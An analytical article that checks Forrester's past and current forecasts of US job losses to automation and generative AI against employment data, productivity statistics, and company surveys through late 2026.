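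| August 2015 | 2025 | 16% (22.7 million) | 9% (13.6 million) | –7% (–9.1 million) |
| April 2017 | 2027 | 17% (24.7 million) | 10% (14.9 million) | –7% (–9.8 million) |
| November 2017 | 2018 | 9% | 2% | –7% |
| Late 2018 | 2019 | 10% | 3% | –7% |
| June 2019 | 2030 | 29% | 13% | –16% |
| 2022 | 2032 | 7% (11 million) | 9.6 million | –1.4 million |
| 2023 | 2030 | 4.9% (about 7.9 million) | – | – |
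| December 2025 | 2030 | 6.1% (10.4 million) | – | – |

### The 2015 forecast

In Forrester's *Robots Won't Steal All The Jobs*, Gownder tried to reassure people who had read Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. He complained that the most alarming forecasts had the vaguest dates, and he included a date in his own forecast.

The 22.7 million jobs Gownder expected to be lost are 16% of about 142 million, roughly the number of US payroll jobs at the time. A net loss of 9.1 million would have left about 133 million in 2025. The actual average that year was 158.4 million, according to Chapman University, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest revision. If Gownder was forecasting total employment, his forecast was about 26 million jobs too low.

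The household survey, which counts people instead of jobs, supports the same conclusion. It found an average of 163.5 million people at work in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is more than the entire labor force at the end of 2015, which was 157.6 million, including unemployed people, according to the bureau's *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population by sex and age*. The 2025 average leaves out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey, but one missing month can't account for a difference of 5.9 million.

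This test may be unfair to Gownder, though. The 13.6 million new jobs in his forecast were only those that automation itself would create, such as repairing robots. He wasn't trying to count jobs created by population growth or rising demand for health care. On this reading, his net figure is the effect of automation alone on employment. It could be right if the US would have had 167.5 million payroll jobs in 2025 without the automation of the previous ten years.

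It's hard to see who would have filled another 9.1 million jobs in 2025. Even if all 7.3 million unemployed people had taken one, employers would have needed nearly 2 million more workers from outside the labor force. There is also little sign that automation had driven people out of the labor force. The share of adults working or looking for work was 62.6% at the end of 2015 and 62.4% in 2025. A net loss of 9.1 million jobs to automation is therefore very unlikely on either reading.

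Employment data can be strong evidence against a net forecast, but they can hardly test a gross one such as Forrester's 22.7 million. Spread over ten years, that is 2.3 million jobs a year, and private employers shed 30.1 million in 2025 alone. Automation could have caused one in thirteen of those losses without the data showing it, because the bureau doesn't record whether a machine took over the work. Forrester's current forecast of 10.4 million is apparently also gross and has no public figure for new jobs beside it, so it will be harder to check in 2030 than the 2015 forecast is now.

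There are still reasons to doubt the 22.7 million. Gownder wrote in *Robots will transform, not replace, human work* that his model assumed driverless cars would begin to take off in 2020 and speed up job losses elsewhere. That date was too early. The figures for new jobs were also inconsistent. In the same article he expected one new job for every ten lost, but his totals work out to six for every ten. When Forrester repeated the forecast in *Robots, AI Will Replace 7% Of US Jobs By 2025*, it kept the 9% figure for new jobs but lowered the corresponding number from 13.6 million to 8.9 million.

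Another Forrester analyst, Brian Hopkins, expected automation to replace 6% of US jobs by 2021, with the biggest effects in transportation, logistics and customer service, according to The Next Web's *Robots will ‘steal’ six percent of US jobs by 2021, report suggests* (2016). Payrolls averaged about 146 million in 2021, more than in 2015, even after the pandemic. But Hopkins forecast gross losses, so again the total doesn't refute the forecast.

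### Did automation eliminate 9% of jobs in 2018?

The oddest number in the table comes from Forrester's *Predictions 2018*, which said automation "will only eliminate 9% of US jobs in 2018" while creating 2%. Technology Magazine's *Automation to eliminate 9% of US jobs in 2018, Forrester predicts* treated this as a loss over one year, which is the sentence's ordinary meaning.

The US did not have a net loss of 7% of its jobs in 2018. Employers had 149.8 million payroll jobs that December, according to *All Employees, Total Nonfarm (PAYEMS)*, a data series on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED website. If jobs had fallen 7% to reach that level, the year would have begun with 161 million, more than the country had in 2025.

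The 9% figure is implausible even as a count of gross losses. Nine percent of jobs was about 13 million, well over 40% of the jobs that private employers now shed in a year for any reason. It was also more than half of the 17% that Forrester had forecast for a full decade seven months earlier. On the same page as the 9% forecast, Forrester expected software bots to "replace and/or augment" 571,000 office and sales positions in 2018, or about 0.4% of jobs.

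More charitably, the 9% may be a running total since 2015. Forrester's *How Automation Is Impacting Enterprises In 2019* (2019), a review of its own predictions, suggests this by describing the next year's figure, 10%, as jobs lost "by the end of 2019". The arithmetic is stronger evidence than the wording. Lost jobs rise from 9% in 2018 to 10% in 2019, and if they keep rising by one point a year, they reach 16% in 2025. New jobs rise from 2% to 3%, and at the same pace they reach 9% in 2025. Those are exactly the two figures in the 2015 forecast. Somebody probably read the 2018 values off a cumulative curve and reported them as changes in a single year.

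Even then, automation would have had to eliminate nearly 13 million jobs in about four years. At the recent rate of 7.4 million every three years, fewer than 10 million workers would be displaced in that time for all reasons combined. The number could be right only if employers also eliminated a great many jobs by not replacing people who left. The 2018 figure was wrong as a forecast for that year, and as a running total it looks too high, though nobody can check it.

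Forrester's next forecast for a single year was far smaller. *Predictions 2020* forecast that automation would replace a net 1.06 million jobs, about 0.7% of the total, among three groups of office and knowledge workers. The pandemic then made it impossible to test the forecast fairly.

### A quarter of all tasks by 2019

In his 2015 blog post, Gownder also forecast that by 2019 people would hand over 25% of all job tasks to software, robots or customers serving themselves. In his article from the same year, he instead forecast a change of "at least 25%" in every job category, which is a different claim. Forrest (2017) reported in *Robots will steal 24.7 million jobs and create 14.9 million new jobs* that the 2017 update moved the date from 2019 to 2018.

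No official statistics, including O\*NET, measure this directly, but it can be checked indirectly. If machines had taken over a quarter of everyone's work and people had done nothing new with the time, three workers could have done what four did before. Either employers would have needed a quarter fewer hours of labor, or output per hour would have risen by a third in four years. Hours plainly didn't fall that much, since payrolls had grown to 150.1 million by January 2019, and a one-third rise in output per hour would have been extraordinary.

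People might instead have filled the time saved with other work. Gownder gives the example of a finance director in the 1960s, who spent much of the day on arithmetic until spreadsheets automated it, and then moved on to strategy. This is a good account of how jobs change, but it also means that almost any employment figure would fit the forecast.

Forrester's later numbers suggest that its 2015 forecast was too ambitious. In its 2022 edition, Forrester expected technology to have touched 80% of jobs by 2030, according to CRM Buyer's *Forrester Predicts Net Loss of 1.42 Million US Jobs to Automation*. A job counts as touched if a machine takes over even one task, such as filing expense reports. In 2015, Forrester had expected much deeper change in every category of job by 2019.

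### The salespeople who kept their jobs

Forrester has publicly examined one of its failed forecasts in detail. In 2015, its *One Million B2B Sales Jobs Eliminated By 2020* forecast that 1 million Americans who sell to other businesses, a fifth of the total, would lose their jobs by 2020 because their customers would order online.

Two years later, Forrester announced that a follow-up report by Andy Hoar, the lead analyst, "validates Forrester's initial predictions". Another Forrester analyst, Mary Shea, said that the jobs were disappearing faster than predicted, according to WARC, a marketing research service. But Forrester's announcement didn't show how many salespeople were still employed. Its evidence was mostly about customers. For example, the share of business buyers who would rather do their own research than talk to a sales representative had risen from 53% to 68%.

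By 2020 there were 158,000 more of these sales jobs than in 2012, even after the pandemic's losses, according to Forrester's *Why Automation May Not Mean Workforce Reductions*. In it, the analyst Andrew Bartels examined why the forecast was wrong. Jobs selling goods fell slightly, and low-paid telemarketing jobs fell the most, but managerial jobs and jobs selling services grew by more than these losses. Forrester had assumed that online ordering would work as well for services as for goods, and it had missed how fast businesses were increasing their spending on services. Growing industries hired more salespeople whatever software they bought. Bartels found only a very loose connection between an industry's spending on software and its gains or losses in jobs.

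He advised caution about expecting newer technologies, including AI, to cut more jobs than older ones did. How far that applies to today's AI is debatable, since a language model can discuss a customer's needs and draft a proposal, which an ordering website from 2015 couldn't do. But the earlier forecast failed because employers still wanted more salespeople, even though customers changed how they bought things much as Forrester expected. The current forecast depends on a similar guess about employers.

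### Forecast losses per year

The forecasts cover periods of one to eleven years, so comparing the share of jobs lost per year is fairer. That rate, like the monthly figures for the latest forecast, depends on whether the first calendar year counts in full, so the table shows it both ways. The table leaves out the forecasts for 2018 and 2019.

| Forecast | Jobs lost | Years | Lost per year | Lost per year, counting the first year in full |
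| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 16% | 10 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 2017 | 17% | 10 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 2019 | 29% | 11 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 2022 | 7% | 10 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 4.9% | 7 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Latest | 6.1% | 5 | 1.2% | 1.0% |

By either count, jobs disappear about 1.7 times as fast in the latest forecast as in the 2023 one, but more slowly than in the 2015 and 2017 forecasts, which Forrester made before generative AI existed as a product.

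The 29% is from Forrester's *The Future Of Work Is Dynamic And Adaptive* (2019). That forecast ran to 2030, as do the two most recent ones, so they can be compared directly. If the 29% had been lost at an even pace, about 18% of jobs would have gone between 2023 and 2030. In 2023 Forrester put the loss for those years at 4.9%, roughly a quarter as much. In the intermediate 2022 edition, Forrester called the losses "modest" and didn't mention that it had recently expected far larger ones. Forrester thus cut its estimate by three quarters in four years, then raised the yearly rate by two thirds in the next two or three. Forecasters should revise their estimates as evidence comes in, but with revisions this large, Forrester probably can't predict the losses in 2030 to the nearest tenth of a percent.

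### What changed after 2023

In its 2023 edition, Forrester seems to have expected automation to eliminate about a million jobs a year at a steady pace, with generative AI causing a growing share of the losses. The edition put losses to generative AI at 90,000 in 2023, or 9.3% of all losses to automation that year, according to IT World Canada's *AI will influence more jobs than it replaces*. That implies about 970,000 jobs lost to all automation in 2023. Eight years at that rate make 7.7 million, close to the edition's total of about 7.9 million for 2030.

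| | 2023 edition | Latest edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs lost to generative AI | 2.4 million | 5.17 million |
| Jobs lost to other automation | about 5.5 million | about 5.2 million |
| All jobs lost | about 7.9 million | 10.4 million |
| Jobs influenced by generative AI | 11.08 million (6.9%) | about 34 million (20%) |

Generative AI accounts for the whole increase in the total. The latest edition also covers two fewer years, so the forecast yearly loss to generative AI has roughly tripled, from about 340,000 jobs to just over a million.

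Forrester gives a few reasons for the change. Companies can now use AI agents to build more accurate applications that solve specific problems. They have also invested widely in generative AI, and the market has learned from their failures and successes how to get better results. These are sensible reasons to raise a forecast, but Forrester hasn't said how many job losses each one adds. It also concedes, citing MIT researchers, that generative AI hasn't yet improved companies' profits.

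None of this explains the change in the rest of the forecast. Forecast losses to robots, office software and other automation are still a little over 5 million, but over fewer years, so the losses per year have risen by between a quarter and a third. Agents can't be the cause, since Forrester counts them under generative AI. The analysts may have updated their data on robots, or the larger number of US jobs may account for a little of the increase.

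The editions may also differ on which workers will lose their jobs. In 2023 Forrester expected office and administrative positions to make up nearly half of all losses. The same share of the current 10.4 million would be about 5 million. Forrester now focuses much more on software developers.

Gownder describes a "nearly fourfold" rise in influenced jobs, but the published figures, 6.9% and 20%, give a rise of about threefold. His description would be right if the 2023 edition had a little over 5% of jobs *strongly* influenced. He may instead have compared yearly rates. Dividing 6.9% by eight years and 20% by six gives 0.86% and 3.3% a year, a ratio of 3.9. That would be an odd measure, because an influenced job still exists the following year and doesn't need influencing again.

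## What do productivity figures say about AI replacing workers?

Gownder's main evidence against a job apocalypse is labor productivity, or output per hour worked. The official figures make it very unlikely that machines have already replaced a large share of American workers, but they are too coarse to reveal losses of the size Forrester forecasts. Productivity has also grown somewhat faster than in the figures Gownder cited.

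### Gownder's argument

Gownder told Visionary Marketing that a jobs apocalypse would mean fewer people working, and "those people would have to be producing more output." If machines took over jobs on a huge scale and the country still produced as much with fewer hours of work, output per hour would jump. It hasn't, so he concludes that machines are not replacing workers on that scale.

Very large job losses would show up clearly in productivity figures. If machines took over a fifth of all work in five years and total output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by 25%, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. That is 4.6% a year before counting any other improvement, far above any of the growth rates Gownder cites.

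| Period | Productivity growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% |
| 1990–2001 | 2.1% |
| 2001–2007 | 2.8% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Current business cycle, from late 2019 | 1.8% |
| Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 | 2.2% |

These figures come from his interviews with Visionary Marketing and The Register. Landymore reports the figures for 1990–2001 and 2007–2019, and *AI is everywhere, but nowhere in recent productivity data* includes the figure for 2001–2007.

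Since ChatGPT's release, productivity growth has been 0.7 percentage points above the 1.5% of the previous cycle, which is the better baseline for judging whether growth changed when generative AI arrived. The increase is noticeable, though far too small for mass replacement. Gownder's comparison with the 1950s and 1960s doesn't show this increase because the latest rates are still below the 2.7% of the postwar decades.

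### Solow's paradox and the computer boom

Gownder likes to cite the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that companies had expected computers to speed up productivity growth, but it fell from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% afterwards. Gownder believes AI is also missing from the productivity statistics today. He adds that the PC revolution showed up in the figures less than people imagine, except from 2001 to 2007.

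His choice of periods hides part of the computer-era surge, though. The periods are mostly business cycles, a standard way to compare growth rates, but the surge began in the middle of one. Productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from 1987 to 1995, when PCs were already common in offices, and growth then sped up, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. If growth was 1.5% in the first half of the 1990–2001 cycle, it must have been about 2.7% in the second half to average 2.1%. With the 2.8% of 2001–2007, that makes about twelve years of fast growth, starting eight years after Solow's remark.

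Solow's paradox also poses a problem for Gownder's own test. If a technology can change work everywhere without affecting the statistics, then flat statistics are weak evidence that AI isn't changing work. The test still holds only because replacing workers, unlike many other changes to work, raises output per hour. A PC that helps an accountant make neater spreadsheets may never affect that figure, but a machine that does the accountant's whole job raises it because the same accounts get done without the accountant's hours.

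### How the test can miss lost jobs

The argument assumes that output holds up. If laid-off workers stop spending and other businesses shrink as a result, jobs and output can fall together and leave productivity unchanged. That would mean mass job losses without a productivity jump, but also a deep recession. The US economy grew by 2.2% in 2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

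Replaced workers may also find new jobs in which they produce less. In a workforce of 100 people who each produce one unit of output, machines might take over the work of ten. If those ten never work again, output per worker rises by 11%. If they find jobs producing half a unit each, it rises by only 5%. Many people could therefore lose good jobs while productivity rose modestly. Gownder's test is poor at detecting such losses, but they aren't what he means by an apocalypse, since the people who lost good jobs are still working.

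Productivity may also dip before it rises, because companies often spend money and working hours on a new technology before they get anything back. Economists call this pattern the J-curve. A company that dismisses ten clerks and hires ten people to build and check the software that replaced them hasn't saved any hours yet. This delay could hide some replacement in today's figures, but it is a much better reason not to assume that productivity in 2030 will look like productivity now.

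The official measure also has gaps. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) covers nonfarm businesses, which account for about 76% of GDP, and leaves out general government and nonprofit institutions. A state agency or a nonprofit hospital could replace half its clerks without affecting the headline figure. The measure leaves out unpaid time too. Rogelberg describes a Stanford-led study of 200,000 US households, which found that generative AI made online chores such as planning a trip 76% to 176% more efficient. People spent the time saved with friends or watching television, which adds nothing to business output.

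### What Forrester's own forecast implies

The same arithmetic applies to the 10.4 million. If 93.9% of today's jobs are enough to produce what 100% produce now, output per worker rises by

1 ÷ 0.939 − 1 ≈ 6.5%,

or about 1.3% a year over five years. Generative AI's half of the losses, about 3.0% of jobs, implies a rise of 3.1%, or 0.6% a year. If the forecast covers six full years, the yearly figures fall to about 1.1% and 0.5%.

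This assumes that machines do all the work of the lost jobs, that average hours stay the same, and that displaced workers produce nothing afterwards. The last assumption is plainly wrong for most of them. The table relaxes it, counting one displaced worker per lost job and assuming that each lost job had average output.

| What displaced workers do next | Extra growth per year, all 10.4 million jobs | Extra growth per year, generative AI's 5.17 million |
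| --- | --- | --- |
| They find no new work | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |
| They find jobs with average output | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| They find jobs with half the average output | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |

This calculation depends little on whether displaced workers find new jobs, but a lot on the quality of those jobs. If the new jobs are poor, the whole forecast could come true with a productivity boost of only 0.6 points.

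Some of that boost is already in the trend, because the growth rates in Gownder's table include gains from the robots and office software that employers have been installing for decades. AI and automation would add only generative AI's 0.6 points to the trend if the non-generative half of the forecast mostly continues this older automation, or the full 1.3 points if that half is entirely new.

*Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor, 2026) reports that professional economists' median forecast for productivity growth over the next ten years rose from 1.3% a year in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026. With these forecasts as baselines, adding 0.6 points to the lower one gives 1.9%, and adding 1.3 points to the higher one gives 3.1%. The higher baseline may already include some effect of AI, so 3.1% could count part of that effect twice. Forrester's forecast is therefore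 compatible with growth ranging from an unremarkable 1.9% to 3.1%, which would be faster than in any period Gownder lists.

The 34 million influenced jobs should also add to productivity growth. Forrester hasn't published how much more it expects people in those jobs to produce. If AI made each of them 10% more productive by 2030, that alone would raise output per worker by 2%, or 0.4 percentage points a year.

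Gownder's doubts about productivity concern the present, so they don't contradict his forecast for 2030. But both can be right only if productivity growth picks up later in the decade, or if many displaced workers end up in worse jobs. If productivity growth is back to 1.5% a year in 2030, then by the same test it will be hard to believe that machines took over the work of 10.4 million jobs on top of the usual automation.

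Until then, the test will be mostly inconclusive. Annual productivity growth ranged from −1.5% in 2022 to 3.0% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An extra 0.6 percentage points of annual growth would take years to distinguish from swings that large, and longer if most of the job losses come near the end of the period.

### The figures since the forecast came out

Five days before Forrester publicized its forecast, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. Batten calculated in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that productivity had by then been growing by 2.7% a year since the start of 2023. Gownder's figure of 2.2% since ChatGPT's release may leave out the two strong quarters in the middle of 2025.

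In March 2026 the bureau made its annual correction to hours worked and found that Americans had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. Output was unchanged, so its estimate of productivity rose. Together with a new quarter of data, this raised average growth in the current cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. By September the average was 2.1%, compared with the 1.8% Gownder had cited. The 2.1% rate is the same as the average since 1947 and 0.6 points above the average for the 2007–2019 cycle.

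Most of the quarterly rates in the table come from FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* as of August. The bureau has since revised second-quarter 2026 growth from 1.4% to 2.1%, and the yearly figure for that quarter predates the revision.

| Quarter | Growth from previous quarter, at an annual rate | Growth from a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5.2% | 2.5% |
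| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 2.1% |

US nonfarm productivity grew at a 3.6% rate in the latest quarter, above the 2.8% forecasters had expected, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). But quarterly rates vary a lot, and growth over a full year is a better guide. Yearly growth slowed from 2.9% to 2.1% during 2026, as the strong quarters of 2025 dropped out of the comparison. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the latest yearly figure.

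Gownder was right that productivity has not jumped as it would if AI were replacing workers on a mass scale. But he was too gloomy about the trend, since productivity is growing at its long-run average rate after a decade of much slower growth.

Factories use many robots, so their productivity is a good place to look for evidence on the automation half of Forrester's forecast. Manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). It has grown by 0.5% a year in the current business cycle, compared with 2.1% a year since 1987. Robots may be having more effect in warehouses, which the manufacturing figures don't cover, but there is no sign that they are replacing factory workers faster than before.

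### Is AI speeding up productivity?

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, made the best-known case for an AI effect on productivity in the *Financial Times* in February 2026. As Rogelberg reports, he noted that GDP seemed to be growing at 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, while the government had just cut its estimate of job gains to 181,000. He estimated that productivity had grown by 2.7% in 2025. He thought companies were moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it, the stage Ma (2026) calls the "harvest phase" of the J-curve in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*.

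The official figures were less impressive. GDP growth that quarter was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. Productivity in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 2.8% higher than a year earlier in the bureau's first estimate and 2.5% higher in a later one, so 2.7% was reasonable on that measure. But annual average productivity grew by only 2.2% in 2025, down from 3.0% in 2024. That slowdown is hard to reconcile with a harvest beginning in 2025.

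Brynjolfsson has also bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average over 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. He is well placed to win, because growth has averaged 2.1% so far and a little over 1.2% a year from mid-2026 would be enough. Winning would not prove that AI caused the growth, since more than half of the bet's first five years passed before ChatGPT existed.

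The Economist tried to estimate AI's contribution to productivity growth directly. The share of working hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 points. A review of studies in real workplaces found that AI made people 15% to 30% more productive on average. Multiplying the increase in hours by that gain gives roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points of extra productivity growth in a year. The Economist considers even this estimate too generous, because it assumes workers put all the time they save to good use.

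If employers had turned every hour saved into job cuts, they would have cut 0.25% to 0.5% of jobs, or about 425,000 to 850,000 a year. Forrester's forecast implies an average of just over a million job losses a year from generative AI. So even on very generous assumptions, the technology was not yet saving enough labor in 2025 to match that pace, although people have used it more since. Calculations like this are sensitive to their inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 studies, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that used the same formula and reached very different results.

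Factors other than AI may explain some of the faster productivity growth. The Economist suggests that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from less productive industries such as farming and construction, which raises the average productivity of those who remain. A fall in temporary employment had a similar effect. Investment in data centers also accounted for much of the growth in GDP. That doesn't show that AI made workers more productive, because building a data center adds to output whether or not anyone uses it to work faster.

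Immigration may have distorted the measurement as well. According to Fleming (2026), in *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears*, some employers include unauthorized immigrants in the headcount they report to the bureau but omit them from the unemployment insurance records it later uses to correct its estimates. If so, the March correction may have removed hours that people worked, overstating productivity. Fleming is still fairly optimistic. He puts trend productivity growth at 2.5%, the strongest since 1997–2005, and thinks technology companies are making an important contribution.

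CSIS instead attributes the faster productivity growth to many companies shedding excess staff they had kept in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound. Output has grown about as fast as it did in 2013–2019, but labor growth has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth sped up.

That contrast is good evidence against a 1990s-style boom, but not against machines replacing workers, since replacement would produce steady output from less labor. CSIS's comparison of industries is more relevant here. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the cutbacks in labor since 2022 should have been deepest in the industries where AI can do the most. CSIS used six measures of exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million Claude conversations, and found that none predicted which industries had cut back. The amount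 of surplus staff in 2021 did predict it, even when the regression also included AI exposure.

But the industry productivity data stop in 2024, and AI agents have improved enormously since then. CSIS also exaggerates when it says that hours are falling, because they rose by 0.2% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the bureau. Companies can shed surplus staff only once, so this explanation becomes less convincing each year that productivity keeps growing at 2% or more.

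CSIS also cites the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that extra labor and capital can't explain. Adjusted for how hard companies work their staff and equipment, it was just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5%. A company that gives its workers more equipment can raise output per hour without raising total factor productivity, so the low figure doesn't rule out AI taking over some jobs. But with growth this low, AI is unlikely to have made the economy as a whole much more efficient yet.

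Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board similarly judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on productivity growth has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. Economists interviewed for Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) attributed recent productivity growth to strong output combined with weak hiring and a slow-growing labor force, which are holding down hours.

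Workers have not gained much from productivity growth. Their share of business output fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That share would be expected to fall if machines were taking over work, because the income would go to the machines' owners. But it can also fall when companies widen their margins just by raising prices faster than wages, and profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8% over the same year.

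Brynjolfsson thinks AI can boost productivity while jobs remain plentiful. "There is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction," he said in August, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). Although he and Gownder disagree about productivity, both think a job apocalypse is unlikely. Workers who produce more with AI needn't put anyone out of work if customers buy the extra output.

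### What companies report

National statistics can miss changes inside companies, so researchers have also surveyed executives. In February 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research published a study covering about 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nearly 90% of firms reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity in the previous three years, according to Rogelberg. About two-thirds of the executives used AI, but for only around an hour and a half a week.

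The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. That is an extra 0.5 points of productivity growth a year, close to the 0.6 points implied by generative AI's half of Forrester's forecast. But they expected only about half of the gain to come from job cuts and the rest from extra output. In an economy of 170 million jobs, a 0.7% cut is about 1.2 million jobs, while Forrester's forecast implies that generative AI would eliminate about 3.1 million in three years if the losses came at an even pace. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the executives' figure covers four countries and is presumably net of any hiring. The executives may also be bad at predicting what AI will do, because they have barely used it themselves.

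Gownder told The Register that, according to an MIT study, 95% of generative AI projects bring no tangible benefit to profit and loss. Landymore describes the same study as finding that 95% of *companies* saw no meaningful growth in *revenue*, which is a different claim. The study is *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects.

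This is weak support for such a precise number. The sample was small and not random. For AI tools designed for specific tasks, the researchers reported that 60% of organizations had investigated them, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had successfully put one to use. Most of the other 95% had never run a pilot, and about one in four of the organizations that ran one succeeded. The researchers also looked for a return within about six months of the pilot. Gownder estimates that a working application takes 18 to 24 months to build, so many of these projects had little chance of showing a return in time.

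McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that a larger share of companies report some benefit. In its survey, 37% said AI had affected their operating profit at all, and that share was no longer growing. Even a tiny effect counts toward the 37%, and companies that have spent a lot on AI have a reason to report one. Still, a system that replaced a large part of a company's staff would cut costs enough for almost any finance department to notice, so the fact that most companies report no effect is decent evidence that few have such a system.

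### Why faster tasks don't always mean more output

These results seem to conflict with experiments in which AI makes people much faster at tasks, but a task is only one step in making something a customer will pay for. The Economist's article reports two such findings. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT found that ChatGPT cut the time people needed for writing tasks by nearly 40%, and other researchers found gains of 12% to 25% among consultants.

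Software is the clearest case. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work on a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The work then takes

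0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of the original time, which allows 30% more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other 64% of the work would limit the increase to 56%. Further gains would have to come from speeding up the reviewing, testing and deciding, which newer AI agents can also help with.

More releases don't necessarily mean more value either. If customers use the same amount of software and merely have more programs to choose from, the extra releases add little to the economy's output. For programmers' jobs, it matters whether employers want 30% more software or the same amount from fewer people. Forrester lists software developers among the workers under most pressure, so it evidently expects many employers to need fewer of them.

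In other office work, some of the time saved goes to checking and correcting the AI's output. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 American workers, described by Rogelberg, people using up to three AI tools reported getting more done, but those using four or more reported a sharp drop in productivity, along with brain fog and small mistakes. People are not very good at judging their own productivity, so this is suggestive at best.

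Larger gains tend to come when companies reorganize their work around a new technology. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors became only a little more efficient at first, as The Economist recounts, and the larger improvement came decades later, when owners redesigned the floor plans. Much of the productivity revival of the 1990s happened in retail, where computers changed how companies moved and stored goods. Companies also need to reorganize to turn time savings into job cuts. If AI saves each of ten clerks an hour a day, the employer gains more than a full day's work, but no position disappears until the employer rearranges the tasks so that nine people can do them.

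## Has AI begun to reduce US employment?

AI has probably begun to reduce the hiring of young people for jobs in which it can do much of the work. Nobody has found that AI has reduced total US employment, and researchers disagree about how much it has contributed to young workers' trouble finding work. Layoffs are near a record low, so employers who have used AI to eliminate jobs have mostly done it by hiring fewer people.

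### Few layoffs and little hiring

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to Brown's *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its estimates for September and October by 78,000. The monthly changes in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which copies the bureau's figures, add up to 760,000 new jobs in the year to November, or growth of about 0.5%. Employers have added an average of 71,000 jobs a month so far in 2026, down from 86,000 before the revisions and the November result.

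Yet unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% over the same year. The labor force shrank by 1 million, according to Rosenberg's *Shockingly Weak Jobs Report Shows Growth Stalled in November* (2026), and the number of unemployed people fell by roughly 0.8 million, so employment hardly changed. With fewer immigrants arriving, the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low, so weak job growth is poor evidence that AI is replacing people. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work.

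Most of the industries that lost jobs in November are not among those where AI can do the most work. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000, transportation and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI.

Economists at Goldman Sachs call this a "low-hire, low-fire" job market. Irwin reports that in October employers hired the equivalent of 3.4% of their workforce and laid off or discharged 1%, while 2.1% of workers quit. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in the four weeks to early November, the lowest on record, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026).

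AI could still be eliminating jobs in such a market without anyone being laid off or claiming benefits. At October's quit rate, about 250 people a year leave an employer with 1,000 staff. The employer could shrink by 6.1%, the share of jobs Forrester forecasts will be lost, by not replacing 61 people over five years. That is about 12 a year, or one in twenty of those who quit.

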